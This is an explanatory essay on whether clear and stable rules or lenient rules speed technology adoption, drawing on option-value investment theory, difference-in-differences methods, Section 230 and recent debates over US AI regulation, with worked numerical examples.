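# Regulatory certainty, lenient rules and the speed of technology adoption

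## What certainty and leniency mean in regulation

Regulation covers the formal and informal rules by which public authorities influence markets and the conduct of private actors. *Regulation and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, 2025) reviews the evidence using roughly this definition, which comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Such rules affect how fast a new technology spreads, but people disagree about which feature of the rules matters most. Many firms and governments stress certainty, because a company that knows what the law requires, and expects the law to last, can plan around even a demanding rule. Others stress leniency, arguing that companies take up more of a technology when the law requires little of them. A government that wants wider use of a technology could therefore explain an existing duty better, following the first view, or remove the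 duty, following the second.

### Strictness, clarity and stability

Strictness is how much a rule demands or forbids, measured by the cost, delay or lost business it causes those who comply. Stewart (2010), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States*, notes that many studies use compliance cost as a stand-in for strictness. A lenient rule imposes few duties and requires light approval or none. Much also depends on whether a technology is allowed by default. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, borrow a distinction from the legal scholars Pierre Larouche and Yingchao Yu. A "protective" approach keeps a technology out until someone shows that it is safe, while a "permissive" approach lets it in until someone shows that it is unsafe.

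Clarity is how well a firm can tell in advance what a rule requires of it and how the authorities will enforce it. American courts test criminal laws for both, because a law that is too vague violates the constitutional right to due process. The law must give an ordinary person fair notice of what it forbids and give police and juries enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Montana's speed law failed on both counts. It required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" but set no numerical limit. An officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving a nearly new sports car at 85 miles an hour on a dry, almost empty road. When the judges asked on appeal what speed would have been lawful, the state's Attorney General could not name one. The roughly 190 officers who patrolled the roads each applied their own judgment. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme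 Court struck down the speed provision.

Stability is how likely a rule is to stay the same over the life of an investment. A rule can be clear without being stable, or the reverse. US courts use a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case to decide whether something is an "investment contract", and so falls under securities law. The Court still cited that case in 2019, yet lawyers argue about how the test applies to each new financial product.

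Regulatory certainty means clarity and stability together, though writers divide it in various ways. Stewart uses "compliance uncertainty" for cases where an existing rule is hard to interpret or the wait for approval is unpredictable, and "policy uncertainty" for cases where firms expect a rule that does not exist yet. The first is close to a lack of clarity, and the second is mostly a lack of stability.

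How certain a rule is does not determine how strict it is. Speed limits illustrate three of the four combinations of certainty and leniency, since Montana Code Annotated's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions* (2023) now sets numerical limits of 80 miles an hour on interstates outside larger urban areas and 25 in urban districts.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | Montana's 80 mph limit on rural interstates | Montana's 25 mph limit in urban districts |
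| **Unclear** | Montana's old "reasonable and proper" speed rule | US securities law for a new crypto token, as the industry saw it in 2022 |

The entries in the lower row need some justification. The old speed rule was generally lenient, though not for Stanko. A state traffic official told Deseret News, in *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*, that it had been "like an invitation" to people who wanted to see how fast their cars could go. The crypto entry is more contested. A token that counts as a security carries heavy registration and disclosure duties, and whether it counts depends on the product's facts and circumstances, regardless of its label. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), denied that this left firms unsure of the rules.

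### Invention, investment and adoption

Arguments about regulation and "innovation" often treat several outcomes as one. Stewart follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in separating invention (the first development of an idea) from innovation (its commercial success) and diffusion (its widespread use). A slightly different division is more useful for the dispute over certainty and leniency: invention (making something new), investment (the money that firms and their backers commit to it) and adoption (its use by firms or people). A licensing rule might well deter investors in young companies while reassuring the hospitals that buy the product, so evidence about one outcome does not carry over to another.

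Hall (2004) writes in *Innovation and Diffusion* that innovation would have little social or economic impact without diffusion. Hall adds that a potential user usually chooses between adopting now and adopting later, rather than between adopting and rejecting. Because the user cannot recover most of the cost of switching, there is value in waiting until more is known.

Each outcome has its own measures, and each measure is incomplete. Researchers usually measure invention by counting patents. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, point out that patent counts vary by industry, and that research spending, the common alternative, may reflect compliance costs more than creativity. Patent counts also don't measure whether anyone uses the inventions.

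Venture funding, the money that specialised investors put into young companies, is a useful measure of investment because each deal has a date and a dollar figure. But it leaves out what established firms spend from their own profits, and it reflects investors' expectations of future use, which may never come. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen mention another problem with studies of start-ups, which is that researchers mostly observe the firms that survived.

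Approval times measure how long a regulator takes to let a product onto the market, which is one step on the way to adoption. They leave out products that companies abandoned before applying. The average can also fall simply because the makers of difficult products stop applying.

Registrations count the firms, products or machines on an official list, and they can be a very misleading measure of use. In 2022 Gensler said in *Speech by Chair Gensler on Kennedy and Crypto* that there were nearly 10,000 crypto tokens on the market and that only "a handful" had registered as securities. Registrations would therefore have greatly understated the use of crypto. They can also overstate growth in use, because when a government makes registration compulsory, the count jumps even if nobody has bought anything new.

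Survey shares are the closest measure of adoption, since they report what fraction of firms say they use a technology. The best-known American figure for AI comes from a survey that the Census Bureau, the US statistics agency, runs every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. In November 2025 the bureau changed its question from the use of AI "in producing goods or services" to its use in any business function, and the measured share rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes the jump to the new wording, not to a surge in use.

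A share of firms also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but that the figure rises to 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. Two firms can also both say they use AI but rely on it to very different degrees. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, compares a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells with one that has only automated its customer service.

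### Difference-in-differences

To measure a rule's effect on any of these outcomes, researchers must estimate what would have happened without the rule. They most often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group the rule affects with the change over the same period in a group it does not affect.

Take two invented states, Eastland and Westland, whose clinics can buy software that reads X-rays. In January Eastland brings in a new rule on such software. Westland changes nothing. In the year before the rule, 10% of Eastland's clinics used the software, and in the year after, 18% did. In Westland the share went from 12% to 15%. A simple before-and-after comparison credits the rule with eight percentage points. But use in Westland rose by three points with no new rule, perhaps because the software got cheaper. The estimate subtracts that rise:

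(18 − 10) − (15 − 12) = 5 percentage points.

A change in survey wording like the one in November 2025 would have little effect on this comparison if it raised the figures in both states by the same amount.

The estimate is reliable only if three assumptions hold, which Igarashi (2026) sets out in *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator*. One is "parallel trends", which here means that Eastland's share would also have risen by three points without the rule. Nobody can observe this, so researchers usually check whether the two states moved together in earlier years. Igarashi, citing work by the economist Jonathan Roth, warns that such checks often lack the statistical power to detect a real divergence. Another assumption is "no spillover", which means that Eastland's rule does not affect Westland. If a chain with clinics in both states buys the software for all of them because of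 the rule, Westland's share rises too and the estimate is too low.

The assumption of "no anticipation" causes the most trouble for research on regulation, because governments announce rules before they start and people act on the announcement. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) cites evidence that insurers in Pennsylvania changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the state's expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Suppose that some Eastland clinics put off buying because they heard that a rule was coming, and that the earlier share would otherwise have been 12% instead of 10%. Then two of the five points are postponed purchases, and the rule added only three. Those two points will be the most interesting part of the result to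 someone who thinks that uncertainty delays adoption.

### Why the two effects are hard to separate

Even a perfect estimate of five points would be an estimate of the whole rule's effect. Suppose that Eastland's rule added clarity by defining which software counts as a medical device, and leniency by exempting most of that software from licensing. Comparing Eastland with twenty other states instead of one would not separate the two effects, because both changes applied to the same clinics from the same day.

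Real rule changes often affect both certainty and leniency. After the Montana ruling, the state set a daytime limit of 75 miles an hour on its interstates. If drivers then slowed down, it may have been because the law now specified a limit, or because that limit was lower than the speed they had been driving.

Certainty and strictness are also hard to measure separately. In *Taxonomy of Regulatory Types and Their Impacts on Innovation*, a study for the British government, McEntaggart, Etienne and colleagues (2020) consider a hypothetical rule requiring all research staff to take a long training course, and they count the time a business spends working out what the rule requires as a cost of complying. Strictness is usually measured by compliance cost, so a badly drafted rule looks strict, and a study that relies on total compliance cost will attribute some of the effects of vagueness to strictness.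 Enforcement complicates measurement further. *Nesta Working Paper 12/02*, a survey of the empirical literature from a British innovation foundation, notes that most quantitative studies cannot separate the effect of a change in the law from the effect of a change in its enforcement.

Firms' statements are not a reliable guide either, because a firm that asks for "clarity" may want permission. When crypto companies called for more guidance, Gensler replied that the SEC had already given it through reports and dozens of enforcement actions: "Not liking the message isn't the same thing as not receiving it." Gensler was a party to the dispute, and a test that depends on the facts of each product does leave room for honest doubt. Still, his reply suggests asking anyone who wants clear rules whether they would welcome a rule that clearly prohibited what they want to do.

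An ideal test would vary clarity, strictness and stability one at a time. A test of clarity would compare clinics under equally strict rules, say a licence that costs $10,000, where one group has a published checklist and the other has to guess what the inspector wants. A test of strictness would give both groups the checklist but charge one $10,000 and the other $1,000. A test of stability would compare identical rules that firms expect to last for different lengths of time.

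Whether a final rule is "equally strict" depends on what firms expected before it was decided. If a clinic thinks a fee of zero and a fee of $100,000 are equally likely, its expected cost is $50,000. A final fee of $50,000 removes the uncertainty without changing the expected cost. A final fee of $10,000 removes the uncertainty and also lowers the expected cost, so either change could explain a later rise in adoption.

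Filling all four cells of the grid would also show whether the effect of clarity depends on strictness. It plausibly does, since some firms might risk adopting a technology under a vague ban but not under a clear one. Clarity could therefore reduce adoption where rules are strict and raise it where they are lenient. Park, Wu and Funk (2025), in *Regulation and Innovation Revisited*, found a broadly similar interaction in US federal rules and the patents of 1,242 firms from 1994 to 2013. More restrictive rules were associated with more innovation in some cases and less in others, depending on the level of regulatory uncertainty and the type of innovation. However, patents measure invention, and adoption may behave differently.

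Governments do not set the certainty and leniency of rules entirely separately. They come closest when a regulator explains a duty without changing it, or cuts a fee or an approval step and leaves everything else as clear as it was.

There are three competing views of what speeds adoption. The case for certainty is that firms commit themselves when rules are "clear, predictable, and stable", in the words of Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, even if those rules are strict. The case for leniency, reflected in President Trump's 2025 executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws, is that adoption depends mainly on how light the requirements are. The case for leaving rules open is that governments should hold off on regulating while a technology is still changing because, as Meyers and de Streel warn, a rule made too early can lock in a poor technology.

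## The case for clear and stable rules

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen published their article with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in April 2026, a few months after Trump's executive order against state AI laws. They accept that regulation can hold firms back, but write that regulatory uncertainty is "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself". *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*, an opinion piece in DC Journal, quotes a stronger claim from Babwah Brennen, that uncertainty is what harms innovation, "rather than more complicated compliance regimes".

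People who want lighter rules complain about uncertainty too. *AI Regulation Is Coming to Your State*, from the market-oriented American think tank FREOPP, calls a failed attempt in Congress to stop states enforcing AI laws "the right instinct" and presents the "continued uncertainty" that companies still face as a problem. The two camps disagree about how much it helps to replace uncertainty with a strict rule.

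### The value of waiting

Most investments are hard to undo. If a rule turns out badly, the firm can't just sell the equipment and get its money back, so it has a reason to wait for the rule before investing. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980, published in a journal in 1983) gives the example of a machine tool, which nobody can turn into something very different without a prohibitive loss. The paper treats the right to build a project as a kind of stock option. The holder can use it only once, and until then it has value because the holder can still decide not to build.

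Bernanke concludes from this that a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that new information will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. More uncertainty of this kind delays investment even by people who like taking risks.

Suppose that a project costs 100 and that the firm cannot undo it. In a year the government will choose between a mild rule, under which the project is worth 130, and a strict one, under which it is worth 90. The odds are even, the values are as of the day the firm invests, and the firm discounts money by 10% a year. If it invests now, it gains on average

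0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 90 − 100 = 10.

If it waits, it will build only under the mild rule. It then has an even chance of gaining 30, a year later:

0.5 × 30 / 1.1 = 13.6.

So the firm waits, although the project is profitable on average. Bernanke's rule accounts for the difference of 3.6. Waiting gives the firm an even chance of avoiding a loss of 10, a benefit worth 4.5 today. It also delays the average gain of 10 by a year, which costs 0.9.

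Now suppose the government announces a middling rule at the start, under which the project is worth 110. Investing now yields 10, while waiting a year yields 9.1, so the firm invests now. The announced rule is no more lenient than the average of the strict and lenient rules the firm had thought possible, so certainty alone has brought the investment forward.

The settled rule can even be stricter than the firm expected on average. The firm will invest today under any known rule that leaves the project worth more than 100. If the project is worth 102, the firm gains 2 by investing today and 1.8 by investing in a year, so it doesn't wait. The government can therefore take most of the expected profit and still get investment sooner than if it left the rule undecided. This is probably the best argument for regulatory certainty.

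The firm would prefer the chance to wait and see, which is worth 13.6 to it, over the settled rule that makes the project worth 110, which is worth only 10. Rules that speed up adoption can therefore differ from the rules firms would choose, even in an example built to show the benefits of certainty.

The loss from uncertainty depends on what firms do once it ends. Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, models a firm that faces one possible change in tax policy. The firm stops investing until the government decides, then carries out its shelved projects in a burst. This kind of uncertainty delays projects more than it prevents them. The delay matters a great deal for the speed of adoption, but a study that measured use several years after the decision might not detect it.

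The argument also applies only when a firm will learn something by waiting. Bernanke notes that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon has no effect on the decision. A firm has a reason to wait for the legislature to vote on a bill next spring, but not for clarification of a law that has been vague for decades and will stay vague. If lasting vagueness does harm, it must do so in some other way.

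### Lenient rules that may not last

A lenient rule that the next government might reverse can attract less investment than a stricter rule that everyone expects to stay. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, worked this out for indebted countries that had reformed their economies in the 1980s and had seen a disappointing response from private investors. In Rodrik's model, an investor pays a cost to move capital into the activity that the reform favours. If the reform collapses, the investor pays again to get out. To make up for that risk, the investor needs an extra return each year of

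yearly probability of reversal × (cost of entry + cost of exit).

Rodrik supposes that the two costs add up to three-quarters of the value of the capital. With a 10% chance of reversal, investors would then need an extra return of 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5 percentage points, which is two or three times a reasonable real interest rate. Rodrik considers a 10-point increase in the return on capital very large. By the same formula, even a reform that achieves it would make investment less attractive than under the bad but secure policy it replaced if the yearly chance of reversal exceeds 0.10 / 0.75, or 13.3%. So a government that repeals a burdensome rule might get less investment than if it had done nothing, if there is a one-in-five chance each year that its opponents will bring the rule back.

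Rodrik concedes that these examples are somewhat contrived, because they assume that the old policy was perfectly secure. They also assume that a reversal would be bad enough to drive investors out again. If investors would stay after a reversal, the model favours leniency. Removing the old burden completely then always makes investment more attractive, however likely a reversal is, while a partial reform may still make it less attractive.

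The figure of three-quarters is reasonable for a factory full of specialised machines, but a business that subscribes to software can usually cancel. If starting and stopping cost it 5% of what it spends, a 10% chance of reversal raises the return it needs by only half a percentage point. The value of waiting should therefore be large for the firms that build a new technology and much smaller for many of the firms that adopt it.

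Pindyck, who wrote the 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* with Avinash Dixit, drew a similar lesson for governments from this theory. Stability and credibility may do more than tax incentives to increase investment. In *Irreversible Investment Decisions under Uncertainty with Tax Holidays*, Jou finds that a longer tax holiday can even delay investment, if it raises the value of waiting more than the value of investing immediately. This is more likely when the assets are short-lived or the returns are volatile.

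Pindyck and Solimano (1993), in *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment*, tested the theory on data from developing and industrialised countries, measuring uncertainty by how much the profitability of new capital fluctuated. Uncertainty affected investment as the theory predicts, but the effect was moderate. Their measure of uncertainty had little correlation with the usual measures of political instability, and of the indicators they tried, only inflation correlated closely with it.

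### The bad news principle

The worked example shows certainty in a good light because the government settled on a middling rule. Other changes to the example give different results:

| What the firm knows | Gain from investing now | Gain from waiting | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule undecided: project worth 130 or 90 | 10 | 13.6 | Waits |
| Rule known: project worth 110 | 10 | 9.1 | Invests |
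| Rule known: project worth 90 | −10 | 0 | Drops the project |
| Rule undecided: project worth 150 or 90 | 20 | 22.7 | Waits |
| Rule undecided: project worth 130 or 98 | 14 | 13.6 | Invests |

If the government announces the strict rule straight away, it ends a project that would have had an even chance of going ahead a year later had the question stayed open.

The last two rows are more surprising. Raising the best case from 130 to 150 doubles the average gain from investing now, but the firm still waits. Raising the worst case from 90 to 98 adds much less to the average gain, yet the firm invests. A rise of a little over 7, to about 97.3, would be enough. To get the same result by improving the best case, the government would have to raise it by 80, to 210.

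Economists call this asymmetry Bernanke's "bad news principle". A firm waits to avoid a mistake, and good news never turns an investment into one. In Bernanke's model the cost of delay is fixed, so changes among the good outcomes have no effect on whether to wait. In the example they have a small effect, because a more valuable project costs more to postpone. Maoz's *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* shows a related result for firms whose profits change over time, which is that the level of profit at which they invest can stay the same when the only changes are among sufficiently high profits.

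In the last row of the table, the firm still doesn't know which rule it will get. It has learned only that the strict version will be less strict than it feared, which is a form of leniency. Yet the firm might well say that the government had given it the certainty it needed to invest. Part of what people call certainty is relief that the worst case has been ruled out, so when investment rises after a government settles a rule, some of the rise may come from the removal of the strictest option.

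The principle also applies to attempts at leniency that might fail. Trump's order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that the order may disrupt innovation. The piece in DC Journal makes the same point, since firms cannot tell which state laws the government will challenge. A lawsuit that might succeed makes the mild rule more likely but leaves the strict one possible. In the example, with values of 130 and 90, the firm keeps waiting until the chance of the strict rule falls from a half to about a fifth.

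### Over-compliance with vague standards

The value of waiting explains delay while a rule is undecided. A different argument applies to existing rules that use vague words like "reasonable". In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, Calfee and Craswell (1985) analyse how a profit-seeking firm responds when it cannot predict what a court will require, a subject they returned to in a 1986 article.

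They find that uncertainty about liability has two opposing effects on how much care a firm takes. Taking more care reduces the harm a firm does, and so the damages it would owe, but the firm discounts that saving because a court might not hold it liable anyway. This leads it to take too little care. Taking more care also makes a court less likely to hold the firm liable, which leads it to take too much.

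In the earlier example of clinics that buy software to read X-rays, suppose the law requires doctors to recheck "an adequate share" of the software's readings. A clinic thinks an inspector might require anywhere from 0% to 40%, with every figure equally likely. Each percentage point of rechecking costs $1,000 a year, and a clinic that falls short pays a $50,000 fine. Each extra point cuts the chance of a fine by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $1,250, so the clinic rechecks 40% of readings at a cost of $40,000. If the law had simply required 20%, the clinic would have spent $20,000. If the software saves the clinic $35,000 a year before rechecking costs, the clinic buys it only under the clear rule.

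With a fine of $30,000, the result reverses. An extra point of rechecking now saves only $750, so the clinic rechecks nothing and pays the fine. It still buys the software, because $30,000 is less than $35,000. The smaller fine therefore leads the clinic to adopt the software even though the law is no clearer, but no doctor checks the software's readings. Under a clear 20% requirement, the clinic would comply in full even with the smaller fine.

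Vague rules can therefore cause over-compliance, but they do not always do so. Calfee and Craswell show that it is more likely when a slight violation brings a large penalty. If courts charge a firm only for the harm beyond what the standard allows, vagueness leads only to under-compliance. Over-compliance can arise even when courts are as likely to be too lax as too harsh, and firms that dislike risk over-comply more. A government can correct it without clarifying the rule, by reducing the penalty or relaxing the standard.

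Vagueness harms a firm even when its behaviour hardly changes. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov point out that a vaguer standard raises the chance that a given effort will fall short as well as the chance that it will exceed the standard by a wide margin, but the firm gains nothing from exceeding it. They use this asymmetry to explain why large, well-advised corporations lobby for clarity and accept less advantageous rules in return.

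### Small firms

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that uncertainty hurts small firms most, because large ones have legal departments and can more easily absorb costs, put off an investment or change course. The cost of finding out what a vague law means does not vary much with a firm's size. A $50,000 legal opinion takes 5% of the yearly revenue of a firm that earns $1 million, but 0.005% of the revenue of one that earns $1 billion. Calfee and Craswell's result on risk also suggests that small firms are hurt more, since an owner whose savings are all in one business has more reason to over-comply than a corporation with many shareholders. And a start-up with nine months of cash will close before a decision that is a year away.

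However, most of this also applies to strict rules, because a licence fee or a mandatory audit is a fixed cost too. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen's main figure on firm size comes from a study of 61 countries after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect. Profits fell by an average of 8% at firms heavily exposed to EU markets. Small technology firms did worse, while big IT service providers saw no significant decline. These results reflect the combined effect of the law's duties and its ambiguities.

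Anyone who defends clear but strict rules for the sake of small firms should also worry about the lobbying that Baker and Raskolnikov describe. A large company may gladly accept a demanding rule if it is clear, but a small competitor could be unable to afford compliance, however well the government explains the rule. Meyers and de Streel, who think that good regulation can make innovation less risky, warn that badly designed rules entrench the firms already in the market.

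### Evidence on which effect is larger

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen describe no study that compares the effect of uncertainty with the effect of strictness. They cite separate evidence on each, and the outcomes measured are too different to show which did more harm. For regulation, they cite the GDPR study's figures on sales and on profits, which fell 8%. For uncertainty, they cite a study of medical devices, in which the first product of its kind spent about a third longer in the American approval process than later ones, and research on nanomedicine that links uncertainty to slower development. They also cite work on uncertainty about monetary policy, which is not regulation.

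Their stronger point is that nearly all studies of uncertainty find that it discourages investment or innovation, while studies of regulation have mixed results. But an effect can be small even if every study finds it. The effects of regulation may look mixed because some rules build trust in a product and others make it unprofitable. The average effect could be close to zero even if the strictest rules did far more damage than any uncertainty.

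Some of the evidence on uncertainty also reflects the effects of strictness. The Chinese government has occasionally suspended stock market listings, leaving companies that already had approval waiting for an unknown length of time. Cong and Howell, in *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation*, find that the delayed companies innovated less during the wait and for years after they listed. The damage outlasted the uncertainty, unlike in Stokey's model. But a suspension is a temporary ban as well as a source of uncertainty, and the companies had to do without the money they had planned to raise.

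Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues (2017) come closest to directly comparing the effects of policy and policy uncertainty, in *What Affects Innovation More*. They studied patents that residents of 43 countries filed in the United States between 1976 and 2010. They measured policy uncertainty by national elections, and policy by the position of the governing party (left, centre or right). In the year after an election, patents fell by 1.8% and citations to them, a rough guide to their quality, fell by 3.5%. After eleven very close presidential elections, the falls were about 4.6% and 15%. A left-wing government made no statistically significant difference. They conclude that uncertainty about policy affects innovation more than policy does.

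The contrast is weaker than that conclusion implies. The estimated effect of a left-wing government was a 3.3% rise in citations, almost as large as the fall after an election, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the 5% level. Bhattacharya and colleagues also report in a footnote that right-wing governments were associated with significantly fewer citations.

A bigger problem is that left and right are not the same as strict and lenient. Bhattacharya and colleagues' own example is an American energy company choosing between developing solar cells, which the left prefers to subsidise, and fracking pumps, which the right prefers to subsidise. Policy matters a great deal to that company, but gains in one technology and losses in the other can cancel out in a national total. A rule that is simply stricter has no such offsetting gain.

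In their own model, policy matters more than uncertainty whenever the proportional gap in the productivity of innovation under the two parties is larger than the probability that the underdog wins the election. That probability is always below a half, so if one party's rules cut the productivity of innovation by more than half, the choice of rules would matter more than the uncertainty around any election.

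## The case for lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules think that what a rule demands matters more than how well firms can predict it. Their best-known writer is Adam Thierer, who spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) uses the title phrase for a version of the permissive approach in which inventors can develop and sell something new without officials' approval, unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He contrasts this with the "precautionary principle", which corresponds to the protective approach.

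Thierer accepts some regulation, and agrees that precaution can make sense where harm could be immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. Stewart takes an even more moderate view in a review published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, finding that regulation can encourage innovation as well as stifle it.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, applies the preference for light rules to AI. Trump wrote that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", attacked "onerous and excessive" state laws and called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". But his first complaint was that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, which is partly a complaint about clarity. In *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, Marar (2026) similarly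 calls for a "clear federal baseline". Burden and lack of clarity are easy to confuse but distinct, since fifty state laws could each be clear and still cost a firm a great deal in total.

### Clear rules that make a loss certain

If a rule makes a product unprofitable, clarifying the rule will not bring the product to market. Chander (2014) gives an example in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*. In 2011 Netflix introduced a feature that showed members' viewing to their Facebook friends. It offered the feature in all 45 countries where it operated except the United States. A 1988 American law forbids video rental services from revealing a customer's rentals without consent, and as Chander reads it, Netflix would have needed consent for each film. The minimum damages were $2,500 per violation, so one violation for each of Netflix's roughly 20 million American subscribers would have cost it $50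 billion, more than twice what the company was worth in early 2014.

Even so, the law's clarity had some value. Netflix knew what to lobby against, and Congress soon changed the law to let customers consent in advance for up to two years. A firm that faces a clear ban can also spend its money on something else instead of waiting. Most strict rules are not bans, and the argument only works for rules strict enough to wipe out the profit. The firm in the earlier example invested sooner under a settled rule that left it a small gain than it did when the rule was undecided.

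Stewart points out that the resources firms divert to prepare for an expected rule depend on how strict they think it will be, which supports the case for leniency more strongly. A clinic is unlikely to put off buying software just because it doesn't know whether a form will take one hour or three. By the bad news principle, a government that rules out severe outcomes has less need to be precise about the rest.

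### The cost of approval

Every entrant must pay for an approval process and wait for it to finish, however well the agency explains it. Suppose that a firm must spend $1 million now to develop a device, and that the sales would be worth $1.3 million today if they could start at once. Approval takes two years and costs $150,000, of which $50,000 goes to lawyers who work out what the agency wants. If the firm discounts money by 10% a year, its gain is

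1,300,000 / 1.1² − 1,000,000 − 150,000 = −$75,600.

Perfect guidance would save the $50,000 in legal fees, but the firm would still lose $25,600 and so would not develop the device. If the agency instead halved the wait and left its requirements as vague as before, the firm would gain $31,800.

The example assumes that guidance has no effect on the length of the wait. Applicants who know what evidence to send may get an answer sooner, and the record of medical device approval gives some evidence of how much sooner. Approval can also raise sales. If it reassured enough hospitals to raise sales to $1.5 million, the firm would gain about $90,000 even after the two-year wait and the legal fees. A supporter of light rules could reply that firms would then seek approval voluntarily, so the government need not make it compulsory. That argument works if buyers can tell whether a certificate is reliable.

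### Rules that keep rivals out

Supporters of light rules are suspicious when large companies ask for clear regulation. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) quoted the remark "paperwork favors the powerful" to a House subcommittee.

Suppose a company makes $100 million a year and expects to lose $20 million of that to new competitors. The government proposes a yearly audit that would cost each firm $5 million. The start-ups expect to make only $3 million each before the audit, so the rule keeps them all out and leaves the large company $15 million better off. The company also has a reason to want a clear rule, since it might be fined under a vague one. Its support for "clear rules" is therefore not evidence that they speed adoption. With fewer sellers, prices are likely to be higher and fewer customers will buy.

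However, a government can keep the rule clear and remove much of the barrier by exempting small firms or charging them less. Established companies also lobby for leniency when it suits them. In the 1990s, American internet companies asked Congress to protect them from lawsuits, while Hollywood, an older and richer industry, wanted stricter rules. A company's motive is a reason to discount its testimony, but it doesn't determine what effect the rule would have.

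### Learning by trial and error

Thierer's most general argument is that nobody can know in advance which uses of a technology will be valuable or harmful. If the law allows new uses by default, firms find out by trying them, and society learns from their failures and successes. Courts can deal with harm afterwards under existing law on negligence, privacy or defective products.

In 2006 Facebook began showing users a running list of their friends' activity, without asking them first. Many protested. Facebook added settings that limited the feature, and the government took no action. Chander doubts that a European social network could have tried this, because European law required "unambiguous" consent before a company processed personal information automatically.

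Trial and error works less well if harm appears years later, or if the victims can't tell who caused it. Trial and error also makes the law less clear. A firm that can launch without a licence may learn what counts as reasonable care only when a judge decides its case. Thierer expects legal standards for drones to "evolve gradually" in this way. Permission by default can therefore make it easy to enter a market while leaving liability vague, which may lead firms to over-comply or to stay out if the possible damages are large.

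### Section 230 and the internet laws of the 1990s

Internet companies faced that danger in 1995, when a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as a publisher for an anonymous message on its bulletin board. The message had allegedly defamed the investment firm Stratton Oakmont, which initially claimed $200 million. The court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had advertised its editorial control over the site, so a service that exercised no control would have been safer.

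Congress reversed the ruling the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write. In 1997 a federal appeals court went further in Zeran v. America Online, holding that a service was not liable even if it knew about a defamatory message and left it up. The judges reasoned that a service that could be sued for keeping a message but not for removing it would remove anything that drew a complaint.

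Chander, whose research Google helped to fund, argues that such laws did much to create Silicon Valley's lead. In 2005 an investor could put money into a site for sharing text and video without fearing that one lawsuit would destroy the site. European and Asian companies faced stricter rules. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside Japan because they worried that search engines were illegal under Japanese copyright law.

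Section 230 was lenient from the start, since it imposed no duty to check or remove users' posts. It became much clearer after Zeran, and it also proved stable, as it was still in force when Chander wrote eighteen years later. The growth of American websites therefore can't show by itself which feature mattered. Comparing Section 230 with other laws that websites faced is more informative:

| Law | Duty on the website | Clarity | Response |
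|---|---|---|---|
| Stratton Oakmont ruling, 1995 | Answer for users' posts if it controls content | One trial court's view | Industry asked Congress to reverse it |
| Section 230, 1996 | None for most claims over users' posts | Clear after 1997 | Sites built on users' posts grew |
| Copyright safe harbour, 1998 | Remove copied material after a complaint | Fairly clear | Sites built on users' posts grew |
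| Video privacy law, 1988 | Obtain consent for each film | Clear, on Chander's reading | Netflix left out a feature |

Congress could have made the law clear by writing the Stratton Oakmont rule into statute. Sites would then have had to check the factual claims in thousands of posts or give up moderating them. Clarity alone would probably not have produced the same growth. Section 230 is therefore better evidence for leniency than for the view that firms thrive under any clear rule.

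But the third row is evidence against the idea that every duty holds back a technology. Section 230 does not cover copyright, so Pinterest, where people collect pictures from across the web, depended on the copyright safe harbour instead. Investors put $100 million into it in 2012. Fast growth was compatible with a modest duty that companies understood. The comparison isn't perfect, because a photographer can recognise a copied picture more easily than a website can tell whether an insult is true.

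The officials who shaped internet policy wanted rules that were both light and clear. In its 1997 framework for electronic commerce, the Clinton White House called for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". It warned that the lack of predictable law was making businesses and consumers wary, and that some governments might regulate too much. Congress addressed part of this uncertainty in 2000 by passing a law that made electronic signatures valid across the country. The law helped companies mainly by assuring them that their online contracts would hold. Thierer also credits the laws of the 1990s with bringing "greater uniformity and certainty to markets".

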